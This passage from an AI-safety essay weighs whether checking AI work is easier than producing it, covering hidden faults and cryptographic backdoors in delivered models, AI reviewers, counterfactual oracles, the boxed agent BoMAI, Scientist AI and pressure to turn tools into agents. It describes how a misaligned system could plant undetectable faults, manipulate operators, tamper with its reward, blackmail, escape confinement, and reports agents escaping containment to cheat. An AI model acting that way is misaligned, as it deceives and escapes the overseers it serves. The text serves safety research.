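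Hospitals buy software from companies whose programmers know more about software than the hospitals' staff. They can accept it partly because they can inspect it, but also because they can sue the company, and a programmer who hid something lethal in the code could go to prison. It is unclear whether such threats would deter an AI system.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says it fits badly with practical experience in research and development, where checking is "much, much easier" than producing in virtually every field. For example, a referee can read in a day a paper that took a year to write, and an auditor can often uncover a fraud with far less work than it took to commit. Christiano also rejects the idea that any single output must be pivotal, and he says his main hopes for alignment do not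 depend on checking being easier than producing.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks such experience is misleading because it comes from problems that are easy to check. Computer scientists get the intuition partly from NP, but NP includes only questions whose certificates are quick to check. Wentworth sees a similar selection in business, where people mostly outsource work whose results they can judge, since it is hard to pay for work when you cannot tell whether it is good. Even then, he thinks, most goods have flaws that buyers would have paid to avoid if they had known to look for them. For example, an office chair may feel fine in the shop but cause neck pain months later.

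The buyer is still better off with that chair than with one made at home, but checking can be much easier than producing without being reliable. Suppose the dosing program would take people 2,000 hours to write, and a 50-hour review finds 95 per cent of serious faults. Checking then takes a fortieth of the time, which makes the work worth delegating and is the point of Christiano's remark. But if the program contains one fault that could kill patients, the review has a 1 in 20 chance of missing it, which is Yudkowsky's worry.

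### What the hospital needs to find out

The word "checking" also covers three different questions:

1. Does the program do what the hospital asked?
2. Does it do anything else?
3. If its author were hiding something, would the checkers notice?

The easiest thing to check is whether the program gives the right doses. The pharmacists can run it on 10,000 past patients whose correct doses they know. If a fault affects 1 patient in 1,000 at random, the chance that it escapes all 10,000 tests is about 1 in 22,000. Similarly, Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, but people can quickly check whether it works.

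Some outputs do not allow even this. A plan for a second hospital, for example, has no past cases to test it on, and its results may take ten years to appear.

A program that gives perfect doses might also save patients' names in a file that anyone on the network can open, or slow down the intensive-care ward's computers every night. Comparing doses would not reveal either problem. As with the water company's specification, the checkers have to think of such problems before they can look for them. They can reduce the number they have to think of by running the program on a separate computer with no network connection and wiping everything it stores after each calculation.

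The checkers' ability to notice a hidden fault is the hardest thing to assess, because a hostile author can put the fault where tests are unlikely to find it. Suppose the program gives ten times the correct dose to any patient whose eight-digit hospital number matches one secret value. Ten thousand tests on random numbers have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that value. A dose limit would block this fault, but an author who knew the limit could stay below it and still give some patients too much.

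Someone who reads the code might spot the secret number, so the author would have to disguise it. The hospital can reject any code its staff find hard to follow and ask for a plainer version. This is a good rule because it does not depend on the author's honesty. But it also excludes programs that work better because they use methods the staff don't understand.

A system trained to win its judges' approval can learn to exploit their errors, much as the chatbot trained on user ratings did, so its output can contain hidden faults even if it has no plan to deceive.

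Even a weak check is valuable if a hostile system has to get past it many times. If reviewers notice a planted fault only 5 per cent of the time, and the system plants one in each of 100 programs, they have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one. They would then know not to trust the other 99 programs. But if the system needs only one fault, it can plant just one and succeed 95 per cent of the time.

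Most experience in research and development therefore supports Christiano's view about judging whether an output does what people asked. It is much weaker evidence about hidden faults, because most engineers and scientists were not trying to sabotage their own work.

### Asking another AI to find the faults

A second AI system can help people find what they would miss. The recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* notes that people are not very good at finding all the bugs in code, but if another language model points out a possible bug, they can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. In the hospital, a reviewing model might report that line 2,316 multiplies the dose by ten for one patient number. A pharmacist could confirm this in a minute by entering that number.

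This is a strong reply to Yudkowsky, because the pharmacist only has to judge one specific claim that she can test. She does not need to be as clever as the program's author. The method can confirm a fault, but it cannot show that a program has none, since a reviewing model that reports nothing may have missed one.

The hospital can plant a hundred known faults and count how many the reviewer finds. Finding 97 would be good evidence that the reviewer can find faults of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can find faults devised by an author much cleverer than the hospital's programmers.

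The reviewing model may also be misaligned. Yudkowsky imagines one AI that designs a machine and secretly wants to make staples, and another that checks the design and secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer could promise the checker half the universe for approving the design. He thinks this deal requires the checker to verify that the designer is committed to its promise, which he says systems of human-level intelligence could not do. The objection applies to pairs of very advanced systems, so a hospital could reasonably use a weaker model as its reviewer.

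### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Instead of writing rules for the dose, the AI system could train a machine-learning model on patients' records and deliver that. The model might consist of millions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. It could contain a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a secret trigger, and behave normally until someone who knew the trigger included it in an input.

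In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues consider a client who pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "standard dose" and "reduced dose". They prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

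One of their methods uses a digital signature, a code that a program can recognise but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor activates when the input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge one to activate it. Other versions remain hidden even from people who can examine everything inside the model.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, Christiano's rule that checking work is easier than producing it has at least one proven exception, and there is no general guarantee that enough testing will reveal whatever a model's author has hidden. The theorem doesn't cover every kind of program or show that any AI system has planted a backdoor. Using a backdoor also requires someone to feed the model the prepared input, which a confined system could arrange only through an accomplice or another output channel.

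The hospital may still be able to weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is sometimes possible. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to a question from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

As a simplified example, suppose the correct dose is always 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but a backdoor multiplies the dose by ten for a weight of exactly 70.31 kilograms. When a patient of that weight arrives, the hospital picks a random number, such as 23.46, and adds it to the weight. It asks the model for the doses at 93.77 and 23.46 kilograms, gets 187.54 and 46.92 milligrams, and subtracts the second from the first to get 140.62 milligrams, the correct dose for 70.31 kilograms. The hospital doesn't need to know about the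 backdoor, because the model never receives the weight that triggers it.

The trick works because the hospital knows that the correct doses lie on a straight line. The methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require neither a straight line nor access to the model's internals. But their technique for removing every backdoor assumes that the correct answers come close to another particular mathematical form. A hospital would have to know that its dosing problem fits such a form, and it is hard to see what form a business plan or a research paper would fit.

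### Reviewing twice as much code

People also have limited time for checking, and AI systems increase the amount to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the changes become part of the product.

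The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Their estimates use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

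The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

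In absolute terms, people reviewed more pull requests than before. On these figures, for every 100 pull requests the company used to have, it later had about 310. The number on which a person commented rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Both before and after, a person approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to add, while others may have just clicked a button.

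Reviewers seem to have treated AI-written changes at least as carefully as others. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

There was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. One measure was the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. This share fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers after they started using AI. Engineers would have had to revert changes that broke the product, so this is good evidence that weaker review did not let many of them through.

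But a revert happens only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new code written by AI.

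Revert rates are even less informative about rare, serious faults. A company that makes 10,000 changes a year and reverts 200 of them has a revert rate of 2 per cent. If it also found and reverted five more changes with planted faults, the rate would rise to only 2.05 per cent. If nobody had triggered those faults yet, the rate would not rise at all. A flat revert rate would give the hospital some confidence that programs reviewed this way usually work, but almost none that its dosing program contains no secret patient number.

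The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies' experience may differ. It shows that a company can meet its output target while people read a shrinking share of what it produces, though it gives no evidence that the tools were hiding anything.

### Judging research done by AI agents

Reviewers of research can't test a new idea on a set of past patients, so they often rely on indirect signs of quality. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, says reviewers have long treated clear, thorough prose as evidence of clear thinking and careful methods. Since AI can now produce competent academic prose on demand, Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. That would remove a misleading signal but leave reviewers with the slower work of judging the methods and results.

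In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for the best possible judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

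They rejected both, scoring one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of computation, but they drew broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets. One agent tested a few possible signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. A rerun of that project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

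The graders rated their certainty at 4 and 5 out of 5. Ordinary peer review is much less consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions.

AI reviewers also did fairly well. The agents' own reviewing system did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the faults the human graders later found. Kirgis and colleagues take this to suggest that current systems are better at judging research than at producing it, which supports Christiano's view. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts.

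The graders judged only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is close. Still, the graders' complaints about data and reasoning were specific, and the AI reviewers made many of the same ones.

The researchers read the agents' logs and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or distorted a finding, but the main agent caught it each time. The final papers had weaknesses, but the agents had not tried to hide them, so the experiment did not test whether experts would notice deliberate deception.

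The graders had also spent months on the same questions beforehand, an advantage that other checkers may lack. The few hours or days they needed for grading therefore leave out most of the work that made them good judges. Nobody would have that preparation for a question that no human has managed to answer, so the people judging the output would depend more on whether the system had any reason to mislead them.

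## Systems with no reason to influence their readers

A system has no reason to mislead the people judging its output if nothing they do can advance its aims. Several researchers have tried to design such a system by leaving the output channel open but changing the system's aims, so that premise 4, the claim that the channel also serves those aims, no longer applies.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

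A system that aims only to be accurate can still influence its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a market in which investors and customers react to an oracle's profit forecasts. Once people read a forecast, a company's profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. Suppose the company would make 6 if nobody read a forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6, readers' reactions raise the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, which makes the forecast wrong.

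Raising the forecast to 7.8 still leaves it wrong, because the profit then rises to 8.88. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If people always read the oracle's answers and reward it for accuracy, it will learn to forecast 10.5. Although the oracle has no interest in the company, that forecast raises the profit to 75 per cent above what it would be if nobody read the forecast.

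Some investors might prefer that forecast, since it does come true. The danger is greater when more than one forecast would come true. A bank with nervous customers might survive the year if the oracle predicts calm, and collapse within a week if it predicts a run. Either prediction could prove accurate, but if a collapse is easier to predict in detail than a normal year of trading, an oracle that aims only at accuracy has a reason to predict the collapse and so cause it.

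### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this because it earns a reward only for forecasts that nobody reads. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask for a number that they can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle writes down its forecast.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the forecast. This happens with a small probability, such as 1 in 100, and Armstrong and O'Rourke call it an erasure event.
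3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automated system waits for the real profit, compares it with the forecast and gives the oracle its reward.

In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the forecast and S is a *proper scoring rule*. This is a formula whose average value is highest when the forecast equals the expected value of F. A common one is −(F − o)². For example, if the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 misses by 2 either way and scores −4. A forecast of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for an average of −8.

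For the company that would make 6, the oracle's reward depends only on the case where its forecast goes unread, and an unread forecast cannot change the profit. A forecast of 6 scores 0 and a forecast of 10.5 scores −20.25, so the oracle reports 6. Because erasures are rare, the expected rewards are a hundred times smaller, but their order stays the same. The oracle gains nothing from a message that would persuade readers to release it, because its episode has ended by the time anyone reads the message. However, the oracle must have no influence over the draw, because an erasure can only bring a reward of zero or less under this scoring rule, and the oracle would do better to prevent erasures if it could.

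Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the reward rule on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies would make between 0 and 25. The network learned only from erasures, when nobody read its forecasts, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error on forecasts that people read did not, because each company then made 30 per cent more than the network had forecast. By their formula, the typical error on those forecasts would be a little over 4.

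The experiment shows that a learner learns the unread values under the rule. It does not test whether the rule would restrain a clever system, because the network could not plan or try to escape.

An investor who wants to know next quarter's actual profit cannot do much with a forecast of what it would be if nobody read the forecast, unless she also knows how strongly the market will react. But for warnings, people need this kind of forecast. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can prevent from coming true. If the oracle forecasts that a dam will fail in March, the city can repair it in February.

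### The cost of unread answers

To reward the oracle, someone has to let events settle the question without its help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if the operators test the treatment when an erasure hides the forecast. For the dam, an erasure means waiting until March to see whether the dam fails.

The operators can make erasures rarer, but the oracle learns only from erasures. If the chemist asks forty questions a year and one answer in a hundred goes unread, the oracle gets feedback about once every two and a half years. Hiding half the answers would raise that to twenty times a year, but she would lose half the forecasts she asked for.

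The reader also cannot safely ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer disappears. The first oracle might anticipate this and forecast what will happen after she reads the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence the design was supposed to remove.

Even if an answer is erased, an automated system still reads it to score it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate this system. The assumption is reasonable if the answer is a single number, but less so if the answer is a long text that could exploit a fault in the scoring program.

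The design doesn't limit the length of the answer. Operators can ask for 10,000 forecasts at once and add up the scores, so the channel can carry far more information than a low-bandwidth oracle's. But the design suits forecasts better than inventions. If the oracle proposes a new molecule, operators can only find out whether it works by making it, and then the answer has affected the world.

Holtman's version of the oracle works without erasing any real answers. The system learns a model of the real world, then makes an edited copy of it in which the system's screen is always blank. It works out which answer would score best in the copy and displays that answer on the real screen. The city sees every forecast about its dam, so nobody has to wait for the outcome without a warning.

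This design makes learning difficult because the system has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, but in the real world the screen always shows an answer. Holtman suggests learning from times when people were reading answers to other questions, since those answers gave them no information about the current one. The design also requires that engineers can edit the system's model of the world separately from the part that chooses answers.

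### The agent in the sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that could do open-ended work, because a person reads and scores what it writes. The agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.

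Suppose the chemist is the operator and asks for a research plan. BoMAI could print a message that would persuade her to connect it to the internet after she leaves the room. But all its rewards for the episode would be final by then, so any power it gained outside the room could not increase them.

BoMAI still has a reason to influence the operator while she is in the room, because she determines its reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that it would aim to give convincing answers, which would be correct only to the extent that the operator could recognise correctness. They do not consider this dangerous, because people could fix it by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against a plan it had proposed. This is reasonable for plans whose failures are obvious and do little harm, but a convincing design for a faulty drug could injure patients before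 anyone found the fault, even if BoMAI had no interest in injuring them.

Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets high marks. BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator's actions after she left, so she could prevent the damage by doing nothing.

A harder problem is that BoMAI could learn either of two models of where its reward comes from. In one, the reward is the mark the operator gives, and in the other, it is the number in a memory cell of the computer, which someone could alter later. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen. But if BoMAI plans with the second model, it has a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that ends in tampering with the memory.

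Cohen and colleagues try to rule out the second model by penalising memory use. A model that needs ℓ memory cells to compute what happens during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is a half, ten extra cells cut the starting weight to about a thousandth. This favours models in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens, because they need less memory.

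The safety proof assumes that every accurate but dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes.

These results do not cover the period before "eventually". For that period, Cohen and colleagues offer only the informal argument that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Their evidence for the memory assumption is also indirect, since it comes from a public leaderboard of AI agents, where the better performers used more memory in larger environments. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside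 many alternatives. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still calls the agent impractical but defends it as theoretical progress.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wants a system that pursues nothing, unlike BoMAI and the counterfactual oracle, which both pursue a reward. He and his colleagues set out the idea in 2025 under the name Scientist AI, and in June of that year he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero's initial funding was $40 million, while TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports $30 million. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the organisation's safety case, contrasts a scientist, who tries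 to understand the world, with an agent, which tries to change it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) center their design on a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they explain how they hope to keep the predictor from acquiring aims.

They begin with the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, and they think it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation as it does so. Scientist AI's training data would present most writing as a record of what someone said. If an article calls compound 17 harmless, the data would record that its author made this claim on a certain date. "Compound 17 is harmless" would be a separate statement, and the predictor would estimate its probability because its truth or falsity would help explain the article, the laboratory measurements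 and the articles that disagree. The chemist asks about the compound itself, so she should get an estimate of its toxicity rather than an imitation of an author.

Training then pushes the predictor towards the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from fixed starting beliefs and a fixed set of data. Developers must never reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what its answers cause people to do. Bengio and colleagues call such training *consequence-invariant*. The training of the chatbot that learned to lie about bookings was not consequence-invariant, because its reward came from its users' reactions.

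The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues want any forecast the system releases to remain its best estimate after people have read it. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast, that rule gives 10.5, whereas the counterfactual oracle gives 6. For the nervous bank, two forecasts satisfy the rule, and separate code chooses between them using criteria that people wrote and can inspect. It could, for example, choose the safer one. The forecast still influences its readers, but the predictor does not choose the direction of that influence.

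This separate code, called a scaffold, also carries out any actions. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

Training could still, by chance, produce a dangerous predictor, one that underestimates harm in a way that lets a disaster through this check. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any single level of training error, among the predictors that random initial settings could give. C is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

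Those two figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues do not measure either quantity in a real system. They argue that R is tiny because a serious disaster would require many wrong safety judgements that fitted together, or a few enormous ones, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for causing the disaster. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on these two arguments. It also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and groups of predictors that interact.

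The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. The 2026 paper lists requirements a system would have to meet but does not include a finished method for labelling the data. In November 2026 Be Giant reported that researchers were still building the system. According to TRT World, Bengio's early plan was to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a much larger model. He thinks the predictor must be at least as smart as any agent it monitors.

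### Whether training produces the intended aim

The proofs and reward formulas describe what designers ask for, but training may produce a system that aims at something else. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discussed recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

Suppose a counterfactual oracle has given thousands of accurate forecasts in training. It may aim at reward in erasure events, as its designers intended, or it may aim to gain influence and forecast accurately because that keeps it in use. Its answers would be the same in either case, and so would its scores. Its behavior would differ only when an oracle seeking influence saw an opportunity worth taking, such as a question from someone who controls its network access.

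Erasing some answers at random before anyone reads them would discourage an oracle that values reward from manipulating its readers. The oracle could not tell which answers would be erased, and a manipulative answer would lose reward if it went unread. But an oracle that valued something else more than reward would accept that loss.

BoMAI avoids this problem in theory, because its programmers write the aim directly into a planning procedure. A runnable version would probably require training a neural network to approximate that procedure, and the network might not have the same aim.

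Bengio and colleagues consider whether their predictor could contain a hidden process with goals of its own. They answer that any harmful pattern, whatever its source, must appear as coordinated errors in the predictor's safety estimates. Training penalises errors, and they argue that few predictors at any given level of accuracy make coordinated ones.

This depends on C staying small. R describes networks with random settings that happen to reach a certain accuracy, but training does not find accurate networks by choosing settings at random. If training finds networks with goals more easily than equally accurate ones without goals, C could be large. Bengio and colleagues regard any such effect as an accidental correlation, but they offer no experiment showing it is small. They also concede that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, which people would have no way to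 inspect.

Still, their method removes a known cause of manipulation, because a predictor that never gets ratings from its users cannot learn to manipulate them into giving better ratings.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even a predictor with no aims can supply the intelligence for an agent. Suppose the traveller from Leeds has a predictor and a short program. The program lists 1,000 possible next steps and uses the predictor to estimate, for each one, how likely she is to get to Lisbon and back for under £600 if the program takes that step. It then takes the step with the highest probability and repeats the process. Together, the program and the predictor book her flights, although the predictor only estimates probabilities.

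Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be an agent even if the predictor inside it is not, and their guarantees do not cover agents that people build around the predictor. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build such agents.

Searching many options also makes the predictor's mistakes more dangerous. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful but the predictor rates it as excellent, a person who asks about a single plan will rarely come across one, but a program that searches 1,000 plans will probably find one and choose it. The safety check may not catch the mistake, because it relies on the same predictor.

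A program could also make the predictor write like an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that their design need not be less capable than a language model, because a program can use it to generate ordinary text by repeatedly getting the probability of each possible next word and choosing one. But if the program did this for a document by a scheming author, the text would serve that author's aims, even though the predictor was only giving honest estimates of what such a person would write.

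The advantage of the design is that other people can read the agent's goal in the program. The traveller can look up her booking program's goal, which she could not do if it were hidden in a network's weights. This helps guard against accidental goals, but not against a programmer who wants to cause harm.

A counterfactual oracle is harder to use in this way. It can learn what happens when the program takes a certain step only if the program sometimes takes that step while the oracle's forecast stays hidden. That would be easy for a step like emailing a hotel, but not for one like building a dam.

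### Whether such a system still needs a box

When confinement is combined with work on a system's aims, one of the two always appears to be wasted effort. Confinement seems unnecessary if the system does not aim to escape, and its aims seem not to matter if it cannot escape.

But operators cannot be sure that either protection works, so one may be useful when the other fails. Suppose the system has a 1 in 100 chance of having the wrong aims and the box has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 10,000. In practice, a capable system with the wrong aims would look for weaknesses in the box. If the box held such a system only half the time, the combined risk would be 1 in 200. That is half the risk without a box, but fifty times the risk if the failures were independent.

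A leak in the sealed room could give BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world without changing its aim. While the room stays sealed, any such influence comes too late to affect BoMAI's reward for the episode. If messages could get out during an episode, perhaps through a phone in the operator's pocket, BoMAI might recruit someone outside to interfere with its reward before the episode ended.

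*AI Safety* (2026) calls Scientist AI and controls on the wider system complementary. The predictor would anticipate risks, while independent verification and operational controls would protect the system as a whole. Such controls are most valuable if they work whatever the system's aims are, as limiting its output to a few bits does. For example, the chemist could ask a counterfactual oracle which of her forty compounds will perform best, and accept only a number from 1 to 40. Occasionally the answer would be erased, and her laboratory would have to test all forty without help. The rest of the time, she would get an honest forecast if training had given the oracle the intended aim. If it had not, the oracle could still only choose among compounds she had already vetted.

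## The economic case for turning tools into agents

The chemist who accepts only a number from 1 to 40 from her AI system gives up explanations, new designs and follow-up questions. A rival laboratory might let its system order reagents, run the robots and choose the next experiment. If the rival keeps finding drugs first, the chemist's employer will be tempted to give its own system the same control, however safe her narrow channel is. Since at least 2012, writers on AI have argued about how strong this temptation is and whether anything can restrain it.

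### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky (2012) proposed tool AI as an alternative to building a powerful agent with benevolent aims, which he took to be the Singularity Institute's goal. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome from such an agent above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results.

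A tool avoids that gamble because it only shows people the best action it finds. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software could work this way, and he expected the same of advanced AI. He also hoped that a very capable tool would help people work out how to make agents safe.

Karnofsky expected some human checks to be dropped eventually. If a tool needed new data, it could suggest ways to collect them, and people could let it skip reviews of particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. A series of such decisions, each sensible, can turn a tool into an agent. A system administrator who commented on his post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described this as routine. The administrator would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had made many errors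 while learning to do this well and still ran into surprises.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky left open whether a tool might turn out to be the best solution, but denied that it was a simple one. A chess program's reason for a move may be a tree of billions of possible continuations, and nobody can check unaided that a DNA sequence will produce the protein that cures cancer. The tool therefore has to choose how to explain its answer. If it chooses by predicting how the user will react, designing it takes much the same skills and care as designing an agent.

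Users would also have to sort through what the tool showed them. *Tools versus agents* imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. The tool would probably return a long list of plans, including many ways of killing everyone, and people would have to find the one they want.

Yudkowsky also argued that software doesn't usually consult people. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. Users mostly notice the programs that do consult them, so they overestimate how common those are. In his view, getting human advice usually requires too much effort or adds too little. But his examples are mostly small, frequent steps that engineers have tested thoroughly. They are weaker evidence about choosing a cancer treatment, where a mistake is terrible and a few minutes of a doctor's time are a small burden by comparison.

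### The cost of waiting for approval

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that agents will both act and learn better than tools. The argument about action relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only one part. If people account for a fraction p of the time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the whole process at most 1/p times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so better software can at most double the speed of those decisions.

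Suppose a company uses an AI system to close its monthly accounts. In this invented example, the job has 100 steps, the system takes three seconds per step, and a bookkeeper needs two minutes to approve each one.

| Steps the bookkeeper approves | System's time | Bookkeeper's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5 minutes | 200 minutes | 205 minutes |
| The five riskiest | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
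| None | 5 minutes | 0 minutes | 5 minutes |

When the bookkeeper approves every step, her approvals take 200 of the 205 minutes, so a system ten times as fast would only cut the total to 200.5. Having her approve only the five riskiest steps, such as payments to new suppliers, saves 190 minutes. Removing those five approvals as well saves only ten more. With the faster system, though, those ten minutes would be nearly all of the remaining 10.5, so the last few approvals look more wasteful as the system gets faster.

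How much the five approvals improve safety depends on which steps are dangerous. Suppose each of the five riskiest steps has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious error, each of the other 95 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the bookkeeper catches every error in the steps she checks. The chance of at least one serious error is about 5.8 per cent with no approvals and just under 1 per cent with five, so she gets most of the protection of checking all 100 steps in a twentieth of the time. But this calculation assumes that errors are accidents, and a misaligned system could put a harmful action among the 95 unchecked steps or spread it over several that look harmless separately.

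Gwern also argues that human involvement can make results worse. In "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs proposed the moves and people picked among them. Gwern writes that by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, were deciding more games, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

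Chess suits machines unusually well because its rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. But reviewers in other fields may also lose the skill to correct a system if they almost always agree with it. A company then still pays the same for their review but gets less protection from it, which gives the company another reason to stop requiring it.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them, because people want results more than advice. Drivers, for example, want directions only as a way to reach their destination.

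### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next.

Suppose the chemist is testing 1,000 concentrations of a compound to find the lowest that kills cells, and she knows that every higher concentration will kill them too. She has to test nearly all of them to be sure of the answer if she must choose her tests in advance, but she needs only ten tests if she can start in the middle and use each result to halve the remaining range. Gwern cites a similar result for a simple learning problem. To reduce its error to ε, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε if they arrive at random, but only to log(1/ε) if it can choose them.

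Fixed data may also leave out what matters most. A collection of random robot-arm movements might not contain one successful grip, so a system trained only on them could not learn to grip. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

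Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can match a tool by only giving answers, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. As with widening a channel, this does not show how large the gain is.

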